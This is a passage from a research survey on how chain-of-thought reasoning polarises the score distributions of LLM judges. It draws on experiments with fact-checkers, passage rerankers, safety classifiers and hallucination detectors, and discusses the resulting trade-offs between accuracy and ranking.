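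The same thing happens with a much larger judge. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, had gpt-oss-120b check claims against evidence and choose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. The model had to write its reasoning before its verdict. In each of 279 responses, it gave the verdict it wrote a probability of at least 0.99998. In 57 of these responses, the dataset's correct verdict was "conflicting", but the model chose "supported" or "refuted". "Conflicting" was not among its 20 most likely tokens in any of those 57.

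Those probabilities greatly overstate how settled the verdicts were. Xu also ran the model through a different serving system, with the same prompts and greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The two systems gave different verdicts on 62 of the 279 claims, or 22%. Small numerical differences can lead greedy decoding to produce a different trace, which would explain some of the changes. But the verdicts changed more in one direction than the other, so the systems may also have differed in some more systematic way. In either case, a user could not have detected this instability from the verdict probabilities alone.

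Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested which part of the answer a trace controls. Seven open reasoning models answered questions about pairs of sentences, such as whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers gave each model traces written by the other models and cut the traces off at ten points. On one of the three datasets, the source of the trace explained 4% of the variation in accuracy when traces were cut off halfway, 65% when they were cut off at nine tenths and 99.5% when they were complete. The late jump is probably because traces often end by stating an answer.

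The rest of the distribution depended much more on the model reading the trace than on the trace's source. On the same dataset, the reading model explained 83% of the variation in how far the probabilities lay from human answers, and the source of the trace explained only 9%. These percentages describe averages over a whole dataset, so a trace could still affect the runner-up options for a particular item. But there is reason to be careful about taking the mean after a trace, because the small remaining probabilities may come more from the model's general habits than from the reasoning.

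### The main experiment on judges

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that sharpening affects judging. They tested GPT-4o and three small judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which specialises in evaluating other models. They used MT-Bench and RewardBench. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with a better and a worse response. The judges gave scores from 1 to 9, either immediately or after a short explanation. Each explanation was a single greedy trace, and the researchers read the score distribution after it.

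For GPT-4o and Llama, the paper reports the average standard deviation of the judgement on a scale converted to 0 to 1. It was smaller with reasoning in all twelve comparisons. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses one at a time, the average was 0.039 with reasoning and 0.103 without, or about 0.3 and 0.8 of a point on the original scale.

If the direct distribution matched the average over traces, these figures would imply that roughly 86% of GPT-4o's variance lies between traces. But the experiment used only one trace per item, so it cannot test that assumption.

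The narrower distributions often went with lower accuracy. When Wang and colleagues used the mean score, direct judgement won 30 of 40 comparisons, which covered the four judges, pointwise and pairwise scoring, and five groups of test items. These are the pointwise results on RewardBench for two of the judges:

| | GPT-4o, reasoning | GPT-4o, direct | Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B, direct |
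|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.060 | 0.101 |
| Accuracy using the mean | 87.4% | 88.0% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Accuracy using the mode | 85.1% | 84.0% | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| Pairs tied when using the mode | 13% | 17% | 27% | 35% |
| Accuracy of the mean on those ties | 64% | 72% | 60% | 69% |

Removing reasoning raised Llama's accuracy by 6.6 points when the researchers used the mean and by 2.6 when they used the mode. One would expect this gap if reasoning mainly destroys information that only the mean can use. With the mean, Mistral gained 8.3 points and Prometheus 10.6. GPT-4o gained just 0.6, although its distribution had narrowed more than Llama's. The amount of narrowing therefore poorly predicts how much accuracy a judge loses.

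Without reasoning, Llama and Prometheus improved most on the mathematics and code items, even though chain of thought usually helps with these. Llama's accuracy on them rose from 70.2% to 81.9%, and Prometheus's from 61.3% to 77.6%. Mistral also improved on these items, but gained more on chat. A short explanation from a model of this size probably isn't enough to check a proof or a program, and one mistaken remark in it can determine the score.

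By contrast, GPT-4o's written scores were slightly better with reasoning (85.1%) than without (84.0%). Both judges also tied fewer pairs when they reasoned, the opposite of what happens to responses A and B above. Reasoning evidently moved the most probable score on some close pairs, often in the right direction. But the ties in direct judgement were easier to break with the mean. Asking GPT-4o for reasoning may therefore help when only its written scores are visible, but there is little reason to do so when the token probabilities are available.

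Sharpening also affected position bias. When GPT-4o picked the better of two RewardBench responses, its preference differed between the two presentation orders by about the same amount on average with reasoning (0.086) as without (0.087). The mean squared difference, however, was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without. Because the differences range from 0 to 1, their mean and mean square can be nearly equal only if almost every difference is close to 0 or 1. GPT-4o's inconsistencies were therefore mostly complete reversals with reasoning, while many were partial shifts without it. After a partial shift, the average of the two orders could still favour the better response.

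The small judges did need reasoning for pairwise ranking, where they only name the better response. Without it, Llama fell from 80.0% to 76.5% on MT-Bench, and Prometheus from 75.4% to 33.4%. Wang and colleagues argue that comparing two texts is demanding for a small model, so reasoning helps it more than sharpening hurts it. This seems plausible for Llama. But random choice would give 50%, so insensitivity alone can't explain Prometheus's 33.4%. Either Prometheus must have systematically favoured the worse response, or the method of reading its verdict failed. When Prometheus had to score both responses in one prompt instead, it reached 80.9% without reasoning and 78.3% with it.

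On a scale with 99 options, reasoning helped GPT-4o even when the researchers used the mean, by 0.7 points on RewardBench and 1.9 on MT-Bench. This may be because OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. Without reasoning, GPT-4o spread its probability over so many scores that about a tenth of the total was missing, compared with less than 1% with reasoning.

In another experiment, GPT-4o ranked several responses at once without any prose reasoning, either directly or after writing down its preference for every pair. The direct rankings were more accurate on all three datasets, by 3.1 to 7.5 points, so even very structured intermediate steps can hurt accuracy. The study used only one reasoning prompt for each format and didn't try longer reasoning or several reasoning traces per item.

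### Sharpening in newer models

All four judges date from 2024, and none has a thinking mode. Later work gives clearer support for using the score distribution than for dropping reasoning. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that scores calculated from the whole distribution usually beat the single most probable score across a range of judges and datasets. Few studies have made similar comparisons with thinking switched on and off, partly because users can't get token probabilities from most leading reasoning models.

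The effect varies among reasoning models. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested vision-language models on whether an object appears in a picture, and measured how well the uncertainty in the final answer identified mistakes. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the AUROC was 0.492, no better than chance. The answer was already fixed before the model reached the answer token, although uncertainty measured within the reasoning trace still gave an AUROC of 0.647. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, uncertainty in the final answer gave 0.716. The GLM model's scores may still have sharpened, because AUROC depends only on order, and final probabilities that varied very little could still have ranked the doubtful answers roughly correctly.

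### Whether reasoning models reproduce human disagreement

When people disagree about an item, a judge that gives all its probability to one score misses that disagreement. Comparing the spread of a judge's score distribution with human disagreement therefore tests whether the spread is informative. In Wang and colleagues' data, the two were weakly correlated. On 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several raters, the correlation for GPT-4o's pointwise judgements was 0.21 with reasoning and 0.24 without. For Llama it was 0.21 with reasoning and 0.14 without. Reasoning narrowed both judges' distributions but did not consistently make them less informative about where people would disagree.

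Chen and colleagues compared the probabilities from their seven reasoning models with the answers of 100 people per item. In 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, the probabilities were closer to the human distribution after reasoning. A better choice of top answer explains some of this, because a narrow distribution centred on the right answer can be closer to the human one than a wide distribution centred elsewhere. But it can't explain all of it, since on one dataset five of the seven models became less accurate while most of them still moved closer to the human distribution.

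But the comparison may make reasoning look better than it is, because developers had trained these models to reason before answering, and some did badly when they had to answer at once. On that dataset, gpt-oss-20b picked the correct option out of three 43.7% of the time before reasoning and 67.2% afterwards.

A model can also predict disagreement explicitly. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models what share of annotators would apply a label to hateful or emotional posts and to pairs of chatbot responses. The hardest items were those where a third to a half of the annotators took the minority view. Asking ordinary chat models for a chain of thought improved these predictions in 70% of 50 matched comparisons, but models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers beat related chat models in only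 18%.

The 18% figure includes chat models that also reasoned. When the prompt had no worked examples, the reasoning-trained models' average results on the hardest items were better on four of five datasets than those of chat models that answered directly, but with worked examples they were worse on four of five. The models also differed in their weights, so these differences may come from their training rather than their traces. Two other results fit that explanation. Forcing the reasoning-trained models to continue reasoning made no significant difference on the hardest items. And in a small sample of traces, 85% of those from reasoning-trained models focused on the annotation guidelines and relied on the assumption that everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat models' traces focused more on differences between people.

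Extra reasoning didn't help in a broader test either. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict groups of people's answers to questions from 20 datasets. A score of 0 means a prediction was no better than assuming every option is equally popular, and 100 means a perfect match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.80 without extended reasoning and 39.46 with it. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, improved predictions where people mostly agreed but worsened them where opinion was divided, so some of the narrowing happens in training, before a model writes any reasoning.

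These studies either read probabilities after a trace or asked for a prediction. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, instead sampled 30 answers per item, each with fresh reasoning, so their method also captures variation between traces. They asked eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate from 0 to 100 how likely one event was to follow from another, such as worse traffic than usual after an accident on the highway. Between 25 and 30 people had rated each of the 210 items.

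The models almost never varied as much as the people did, and Gemini 3 varied less than the people on every item. This matters for the theory of sharpening because averaging over traces can recover a difference only if the traces reach different conclusions. In the example above, the model rates response A's flaw as serious in 40% of traces. If the real figure were close to zero, averaging 30 traces would give nearly the same tie as using one.

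Low variation isn't necessarily an error, since one person asked the same question 30 times would probably vary less than 30 different people. The lack of middling scores is more likely to be an error. The models gave human-like answers when an event was very likely or very unlikely, but they rarely used the middle of the scale, even for items that people put there. A second group of people also gave those items middling scores.

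The experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused this, because it had no condition with thinking switched off. On 30 of the items, raising reasoning effort from low to high produced no statistically significant change in any model's median score. Claude Opus 4.6, which Kamath and colleagues tested separately, gave almost the same answer every time without returning any reasoning.

Reasoning might also make different models agree more with one another. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models with thinking on and off. Overall agreement hardly changed. On the 21 scenarios that divided the models most, agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.23 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This rise was not conclusive after correction for multiple tests. The models also used very different amounts of reasoning, from an average of 33 tokens per question for Claude to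 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

A trace often includes alternatives that the final score leaves out. In 90 of 100 traces that Kamath and colleagues read, the trace covered other possible outcomes before the model gave its number. Gemini 3 also tended to write longer traces for items on which people disagreed more. In *Threading the Needle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) extracted the arguments for each possible answer from such traces and used them to rank the answers. These rankings matched human opinion better than those from a direct method. Picking one good trace is less promising. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) predicted annotators' disagreements more accurately by averaging several samples or taking a majority vote, but selecting the best single sample gave no consistent improvement.

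In one version of Xu's fact-checking experiment, the judges listed the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict, but they sometimes chose one side even after listing evidence for the other. GPT-5.6 Terra chose one side on 27 claims that the dataset labelled as conflicting, and it had listed evidence for the other side on 18 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 chose one side on 33 such claims and had listed opposing evidence on 23. The prompt described the "conflicting" verdict in detail and gave three examples of it.

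## Yes-or-no verdicts: better decisions, worse ranking

Xu's judges could answer "conflicting" when the evidence pointed both ways, but many judges have only two verdicts. A search engine may use a model to judge whether a passage is relevant, and a safety filter may use one to judge whether a message is harmful. The search engine also has to rank the relevant passages, and the filter has to catch harmful messages without blocking many harmless ones. Developers therefore often use the probability the model assigns to "true" as a score. After a reasoning trace, this score tends to be close to 0 or 1, and a judge that reasons can make more correct decisions while ranking the items less well.

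### How "partly" becomes "yes"

Just before a judge writes its verdict, it has a raw score, called a logit, for each word it could write next. The usual formula compares the logits of "true" and "false":

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}} + e^{z_{\text{false}}}}$$

A direct judge can learn graded scores even if every label in its training data is a plain "true" or "false". Suppose, in an invented example, that the data contain many passages that mention a treatment only in passing, and that the annotator labelled 40% of them "true". The judge can't predict which ones, so it keeps its training loss lowest by giving each a probability of about 0.4. If the annotator labelled 98% of full answers "true", those get about 0.98. In general, the score that minimises the loss for a query $q$ and a passage $d$ is

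$$s(q,d) = P(\text{true} \mid q, d)$$

which rises with relevance as long as annotators say "true" more often about more relevant passages.

A judge that learns from traces has an easier task because, by the time it predicts the label, the trace has reached a conclusion, which nearly always matches the label in the training data. The best prediction is therefore close to 1 after a trace that concludes "true" and close to 0 after one that concludes "false". The 40% remains only as the share of traces that would conclude "true", which can't be seen from a single trace.

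Scores after a trace can still differ in the third or fourth decimal place, which is enough to produce a ranking, but these differences may have little to do with relevance. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced a model's reasoning with an argument for the opposite label. When the model's verdict flipped, the new verdict also had a probability extremely close to 1. The paper calls this probability "extraction confidence" because it reflects how strongly the reasoning points to a label, not how likely the label is to be right.

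### Passage rerankers with and without reasoning

A search engine typically fetches candidate passages with a fast method, then reorders them with a slower model called a reranker. In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained direct and reasoning rerankers on the same 386,000 examples. Each example had a query, a passage, a reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1, and a label of "true" or "false". The reasoning rerankers learned to write a trace before the label, while the direct rerankers learned to write only the label. The researchers also tested the reasoning rerankers with reasoning switched off, by inserting a ready-made statement that the thinking was finished.

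All the rerankers were Qwen2.5 models, and each reordered the top 100 results of a keyword search. The tests were MS MARCO, represented by five sets of web-search queries similar to the training data, and BRIGHT, twelve sets of queries on subjects such as biology, programming and mathematics, where recognising a relevant passage can take some reasoning. These are the average NDCG@10 scores, multiplied by 100:

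| Model size and benchmark | Direct reranker | Reasoning reranker | Reasoning reranker, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MS MARCO | 61.3 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| 3B, MS MARCO | 61.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| 7B, MS MARCO | 62.4 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| 1.5B, BRIGHT | 19.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| 3B, BRIGHT | 24.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| 7B, BRIGHT | 31.0 | 27.8 | 30.8 |

The direct reranker had the best average at every size on both benchmarks. At 7B, switching reasoning off brought the reasoning reranker almost level with the direct one on BRIGHT. On MS MARCO, however, it recovered only 1.4 of the 5.0 points between them. Much of that gap may therefore come from what the model learned in training, not from the trace it writes at test time. (The division is rough, because a model trained to reason is in an unfamiliar situation when it has to answer at once.)

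The small models did better on BRIGHT with reasoning than with it switched off, though at 3B the difference was only 0.2 points. The 3B reasoning reranker also beat direct judgement on six of the twelve query sets, including programming questions from Stack Overflow (24.3 against 16.9) and both sets of questions about theorems. At 7B, the reasoning reranker beat direct judgement only on competition mathematics, by 5.9 to 4.6. One explanation is that a small model needs written steps to connect a difficult query with a passage, while a larger model can often do so in a single pass.

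These wins are less impressive than they look, because the 1.5B and 3B rerankers made the keyword search's ordering of passages worse, with or without reasoning. The search already scored 27.0 on BRIGHT because it used queries that GPT-4 had expanded with its own reasoning, and the rerankers weren't given those expansions.

The scores show the polarisation. On one MS MARCO set, the 7B direct reranker scored about 70% of passages below 0.1, 11.4% between 0.1 and 0.9, and 19.7% above 0.9. The reasoning reranker also scored about 70% below 0.1, but almost none in the middle range and 29.0% above 0.9. These totals suggest that most of the middle-range passages moved to the top. With reasoning switched off, the reasoning reranker scored 21.4% in the middle range.

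An example from the paper shows how this happens. The query was "how to help a jammed finger", and the passage compared jammed fingers with broken ones, briefly mentioning that a splint can treat both. In its trace, the reasoning reranker wrote that the passage mentions splints but leaves out icing, elevation and when to see a doctor, and described it as "somewhat relevant". It then wrote that the question was about relevance, not completeness, and answered "true". It gave the passage a score of 0.999, while the direct reranker gave it 0.374.

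The model had identified the passage as only partly relevant, but it could answer only "true" or "false". With reasoning switched off, it gave the passage a score of 0.810. With reasoning, its average score over eight traces was 0.877, about what seven "true" answers and one "false" would produce. Jedidi and colleagues chose the example at random from passages to which the direct reranker had given a middling score, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. They also don't give a human grade for the passage, so we can't tell which score was most accurate.

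The shares of middling scores can't fully explain the difference in ranking. NDCG@10 depends only on the top ten results, and even the direct reranker scored about 20 of every 100 passages above 0.9 on average. For many queries, the top ten must have come entirely from this group, so the order within it decided the result. Polarisation can still hurt the ranking, because it pushes about nine more passages per query above 0.9, where they compete with those that answer the query fully.

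Comparing decisions with rankings is more informative. Jedidi and colleagues treated any score above 0.5 as a "yes" and calculated F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of "yes" verdicts that are correct). The 7B reasoning reranker had a higher F1 with reasoning on than off in four of the five MS MARCO sets, including 73.2 against 70.2 on the set described above. But it ranked passages better on average with reasoning off.

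The direct reranker, however, had a higher F1 than the reasoning reranker on all five sets, so its lead in ranking could come partly from making fewer outright mistakes. The training labels were also binary, so every trace the reasoning reranker learned from had to end in "true" or "false". The experiment can't show how a reranker would do after learning from traces that end in a grade.

### Safety filters and hallucination detectors

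Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found a similar trade-off in two kinds of classifier. Safety classifiers judged whether a user's message or a chatbot's reply was harmful, and hallucination detectors judged whether an answer was faithful to a reference text. False alarms are a serious problem in both tasks because they block harmless messages or send correct answers back for rewriting. The researchers therefore measured recall with the false-positive rate limited to 1%, as well as accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5.

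For one safety classifier, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner, a dataset of labelled conversations with reasoning traces. These are its averages over nine test sets:

| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at 0.1% false positives | 3.7% | 19.8% |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 13.8% | 40.0% |
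| Recall at 3% false positives | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at 5% false positives | 46.0% | 62.6% |

Reasoning raised accuracy but lowered every measure that depends on the order of the scores. Accuracy rose on six of the nine test sets, and AUROC fell on five of those six. On OpenAI's moderation data, for example, reasoning raised accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4% but lowered AUROC from 0.950 to 0.921. The direct classifier separated harmful from harmless messages better, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for it. Moving the threshold could probably have produced much of the improvement.

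Reasoning brought a more genuine improvement in hallucination detection. With Lynx-8B, a model specialised in this task, it raised accuracy from 71.9% to 83.0% and AUROC from 0.843 to 0.876. A reasoning trace can help here because checking an answer against a reference text involves comparing facts one by one. But recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 46.5% to 35.4%.

At the default threshold, the safety classifier with reasoning caught 76.9% of harmful items but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. A threshold strict enough to limit those false alarms to 1% of harmless items also removes the correct detections that have the same scores. On XSTest, a small set of chatbot replies, the classifier with reasoning caught 97.4% of harmful replies at the default threshold but none at the 1% limit. Without reasoning, it caught 78.2% at that limit.

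### How confidence in a wrong verdict grows

Chegini and colleagues tracked this confidence through the trace by stopping the model after each token of reasoning, adding the start of its verdict line, and reading the probability of "unsafe". In one case, Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning was judging a harmless message from ToxicChat, a set of real user messages. The probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start of the trace to 99% at the end, so the model flagged a message that it would probably have passed if it had answered at once.

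The researchers also averaged these curves over false alarms from several models, and the probability rose steadily towards certainty for each model. This average is less informative than the single example because it includes only traces that ended in a false alarm, which makes a rise almost guaranteed. The curves show that a confident error usually develops during the trace, but they don't show that reasoning produces more errors than it corrects.

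Another count in the paper suggests the opposite for false alarms. Answering directly, the same Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items. Reasoning corrected 705 of these and introduced 63 new false alarms, leaving 453. Reasoning made the model more cautious about saying "unsafe", but its average accuracy on the safety sets fell from 80.0% to 77.7%, so it must also have missed more harmful items.

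This model's recall at the 1% limit was also nearly the same in both modes before fine-tuning, at 29.5% with reasoning and 31.8% without. Fine-tuning lowered recall with reasoning to 13.8% and raised recall without it to 40.0%. Most of the headline gap therefore appeared during fine-tuning. But QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model that the researchers tested without safety fine-tuning, also had a large gap. Its recall was 8.1% with reasoning and 31.7% without.

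The results differed when the researchers asked the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. For QwQ-32B, reasoning raised recall at 1% false positives from 10.0% to 15.5% when this stated confidence was the score. With the same prompt but token probability as the score, reasoning lowered recall from 30.6% to 16.8%. Token probability gave much higher recall than stated confidence without reasoning, but only slightly higher recall with it.

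### The exception of CovidQA

On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19 with reference texts, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unfaithful answers at the 1% limit with reasoning and only 26.6% without. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the small number of errors. With reasoning, the model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of faithful answers even at the default threshold, so a stricter threshold had few confident false alarms to exclude.

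Their other results only partly fit this explanation. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the same model flagged 27.6% of faithful answers by default, and reasoning lowered its recall at the 1% limit from 54.0% to 23.6%. But the false-alarm rate alone doesn't predict whether reasoning will improve recall. The rate was 5.9% on HaluEval, a large general set, where reasoning lowered recall from 66.2% to 45.9%. It was 12.4% on FinanceBench, a set of financial questions, yet reasoning raised recall there from 10.2% to 15.8%. This may be because the model's accuracy on FinanceBench was only 60.2% without reasoning, compared with 89.5% with it.

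Lynx-8B is a useful check because it had somewhat more false alarms on CovidQA, at 4.2%. Reasoning lowered its recall from 68.8% to 57.4% at the 1% limit but raised it from 75.0% to 93.6% at a 3% limit. One would expect a small block of confident errors to cause such a sudden jump, because a limit loose enough to admit most of the block also admits nearly all the correct detections.

The paper's title originally stated that reasoning "can hurt" recall, but Chegini and colleagues changed this to "hurts" when they published it at a conference in March 2026. The original wording fits the CovidQA results better.

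### Lost degree or confident errors

Polarised scores can hide how much items differ in relevance, and they can also hide errors, because a wrong verdict can get the same score as a right one. In the earlier example with four passages, the reasoning judge lost differences of degree but made no errors. If it had also given the irrelevant P3 the top score of 0.99, its AUROC would have fallen from 1.0 to 0.75, and its recall at any false-positive limit below 50% from 100% to zero.

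The safety and hallucination results are evidence only of confident errors, because their labels record whether an item is harmful or unfaithful, not how much. A classifier could stop distinguishing mildly harmful messages from extremely harmful ones without any change in its recall at 1%. The reranking results could reflect both confident errors and lost distinctions, because NDCG falls if a judge ties two relevant passages or puts an irrelevant one near the top.

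Rerankers make more confident errors when they reason. In *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking* (2026), Lu, Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3 models. On BRIGHT, the direct reranker scored 9.0 points higher than the reasoning one at 4B and 6.1 points higher at 8B. They then tested the models as classifiers on pools with two irrelevant passages for every relevant one. On MS MARCO, the 8B reasoning reranker accepted 35.9% of relevant passages, against 25.5% for the direct one, but it also accepted 14.5% of irrelevant passages, against 5.8%.

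With relevant and irrelevant passages weighted equally, reasoning raised accuracy from 59.9% to 60.7%. But the same figures imply that $d'$, the measure of sensitivity from signal-detection theory, fell from 0.91 to 0.70. The reasoning reranker answered "true" more often but was worse at telling the passages apart. Accepting more passages is harmful in search, where most candidates are irrelevant. With 10 relevant and 90 irrelevant candidates, these rates would give the reasoning reranker about 4 correct acceptances and 13 wrong ones, and the direct reranker about 3 correct and 5 wrong. On biology questions, however, reasoning raised the 4B model's $d'$ from 1.08 to 1.20.

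Lu and colleagues mainly blame poor calibration, meaning that a score of 0.9 doesn't correspond to a 90% chance of relevance. The average gap between score and actual relevance was 0.151 for the 8B reasoning reranker and 0.105 for the direct one. But poor calibration can't lower NDCG by itself, because NDCG depends only on the order of the scores. Rounding isn't the cause either, because they broke ties using the exact difference between the two logits, so the reasoning reranker must have put the passages in a worse order.

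### Testing for lost degree when the verdicts are equally good

To show that degree was lost, an experiment has to compare rankings between judges whose yes-or-no decisions are about equally good. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closest to this in *Beyond Polarization*. They first confirmed the basic gap in Qwen models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Reasoning rerankers trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1 did worse than direct ones in 20 of 21 comparisons. The gap also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, so it isn't limited to Qwen.

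Training on better reasoning traces didn't close the gap. People preferred Gemini 3 Pro's traces to DeepSeek-R1's in 70% of 200 cases, but rerankers trained on Gemini's traces ranked passages worse in 14 of 21 comparisons. Results were less consistent for models not trained for the task. Reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on BRIGHT from 11.1 to 15.3 but lowered Qwen3-32B's score on one MS MARCO set from 67.7 to 58.5.

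The researchers then trained reasoning rerankers further with reinforcement learning, rewarding them mainly for correct verdicts. These rerankers matched or exceeded the direct rerankers' classification accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model size and test set. The direct rerankers still ranked passages better in all nine, by 0.3 to 3.7 points.

Before the extra training, the reasoning rerankers trailed the direct ones by an average of 6.2 points, and afterwards by 2.0. About two thirds of the deficit therefore disappeared as the verdicts improved, though Chen and colleagues emphasise the gap that remained. That gap is the best candidate for an effect of losing information about how relevant a passage is, but it is small. When the researchers trained the 14B direct reranker three times, its score on one MS MARCO set had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, more than several of the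 remaining gaps. All nine gaps still favoured direct judgement, but they come from only three model sizes.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write its label both before and after its reasoning. The two labels always matched, so any difference in ranking had to come from their probabilities. Ranking by the probability of the label before the reasoning scored 72.7 on one MS MARCO set and 22.0 on BRIGHT, while ranking by the probability of the label after it scored 68.2 and 19.5.

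This is the clearest evidence that scores can lose information about degree even when the verdicts don't change, but it is weaker evidence that reasoning causes the loss. The opening label is already in the model's context when it writes the final label, so the model could copy the opening label with near certainty, and the reasoning in between might make no difference. A useful control would put unrelated text of the same length between the two labels.

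The paper's theoretical explanation compares the trace to a narrow channel, in which the model loses some of its detailed internal sense of relevance by putting it into words before scoring. This would follow strictly if the model could see only the trace when it gives its score. But it can still read the query and the passage, so it could in principle give the same graded score as it would without the trace. A better explanation is that training rewards the model for copying the trace's conclusion, which predicts the label almost perfectly.

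If so, training on graded labels should help. Chen and colleagues tried this with relevance grades from 0 to 4 supplied by Gemini 3 Pro. Both kinds of reranker improved, but the direct ones still led by 2.0 to 11.3 points on the two MS MARCO sets, so binary labels are not the whole problem. However, half of the final score still came from a true-or-false verdict, and the model gave its grade after a reasoning trace in which it could already have chosen one.

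The same score can also count as either a confident error or lost degree, depending on where the human assessor puts the cut-off for "yes". Suppose the assessor graded the jammed-finger passage as partly relevant. A score of 0.999 is a confident error if that grade falls just below the cut-off, but if the cut-off is one grade lower, the verdict is correct and the score only fails to show how relevant the passage is. The two problems are easier to tell apart among passages that clearly deserve a "yes" but differ in quality, as P1 and P2 do. NDCG over a whole list doesn't isolate these pairs.

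### Later results on safety classifiers

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, also used the GuardReasoner data and trained the same Llama-3.2-1B model with and without reasoning traces. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, so reasoning did not improve the decisions. Chegini and colleagues found a gain in accuracy, but the AUROC of their safety classifier fell, so the two results may conflict less than they appear to. Neither study shows that reasoning helps a fine-tuned classifier separate harmful items from harmless ones.

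At 1% false positives, Na's results closely resemble those of *Reasoning's Razor*. A reasoning classifier caught 10.1% of harmful items, while a much smaller direct classifier caught 44.8%. Na points out that rescaling the scores couldn't close this gap. But the direct classifier was a different kind of model, an encoder, which reads the whole text in both directions and outputs a label without generating any text. Its advantage could come from its architecture or training as well as from the absence of a reasoning trace.

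Na also disputes that reasoning changes the classifier's verdict. A probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations) gave an average confidence of about 0.67 that an item was harmful, both early in the trace and at the verdict. Sampling new traces and taking a majority vote changed only 5.1% of verdicts. Na concludes that the model reaches its verdict before it writes the trace, and that the trace only justifies that verdict.

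Neither result proves that the trace is just a justification of the model's first impression. New traces would also agree with one another if they all corrected the same first impression. The probe's average could stay flat while confidence rose for some items and fell for others. Chegini and colleagues looked only at false alarms. The two studies also measured different things, and a model's internal signal for "harmful" could hold steady while the probability of writing that verdict climbs towards 1. Llama-3-8B reversed 705 false alarms when it reasoned, so at least in that model the trace did more than justify a first impression.

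*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) gives some support to the idea that confidence grows with reasoning. On tasks designed to contain reasoning traps, giving small models a larger reasoning budget could raise their confidence without a matching rise in correctness.

### Rankings without a yes-or-no verdict

In listwise reranking, the model reads all the candidates together and writes out an order, so it never has to call a partly relevant passage "true". If forcing a verdict causes much of the harm, reasoning should hurt listwise rerankers less. Lu and colleagues found that it did. Reasoning lowered their listwise rerankers' scores on BRIGHT by between 0.4 and 1.7 points, compared with 6.1 and 9.0 for the rerankers that judged each passage alone. The listwise models were trained on different data, so the verdict may not explain the whole difference.

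Reasoning still brought no benefit on the test sets. On examples from the training data, it raised the listwise rerankers' average score, which suggests that they had learned to fit those examples rather than to rank better in general. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to solve this. Reinforcement learning cut one reranker's average reasoning trace from 398 tokens to 172 and improved its ranking, and *Stop Overthinking* (2026) reports diminishing returns from longer reasoning in listwise rerankers.

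A reranker can also write a trace without basing its score on a verdict. *Re3Rank* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) has a model reason about the query and all the candidates, then measures how much attention the trace's tokens give to each passage. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text, and it yields a continuous score. The 4B version beat the strongest of 11 other rerankers by an average of 3.11 points on nine benchmarks. Yan and Murawaki also trained it directly to rank, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the scoring method. But the result makes it hard to argue that writing a trace necessarily destroys graded information.

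Polarisation also varies among models that do give a verdict. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of scientific question answering, found that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reduced the polarisation of token probabilities, while gpt-oss and Magistral reproduced it. The paper suggests that weighing several options during the trace may help keep the probabilities spread out. It did not vary the training, so other differences between the developers' methods could equally explain the pattern.

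## Distinctions that are hard to put into words

The reranker accurately described the jammed-finger passage as "somewhat relevant" and lost that detail only when it had to answer "true" or "false". Other differences may never be written in the trace at all. The same description can fit two faces that anyone could tell apart, and a set of examples can follow a pattern too irregular to sum up in a sentence. If the verdict mostly follows from the trace, a judge could miss any difference that the trace leaves out.

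One hypothesis is that a model reasoning in words relies too much on easily named features and simple rules, and so becomes less sensitive to differences that involve neither. This problem would be separate from sharpening, which can happen even if the trace discusses the right features. If so, a model that reasons should make errors mainly where the easily named feature or the simple rule points to the wrong answer.

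### What happens when people describe or explain

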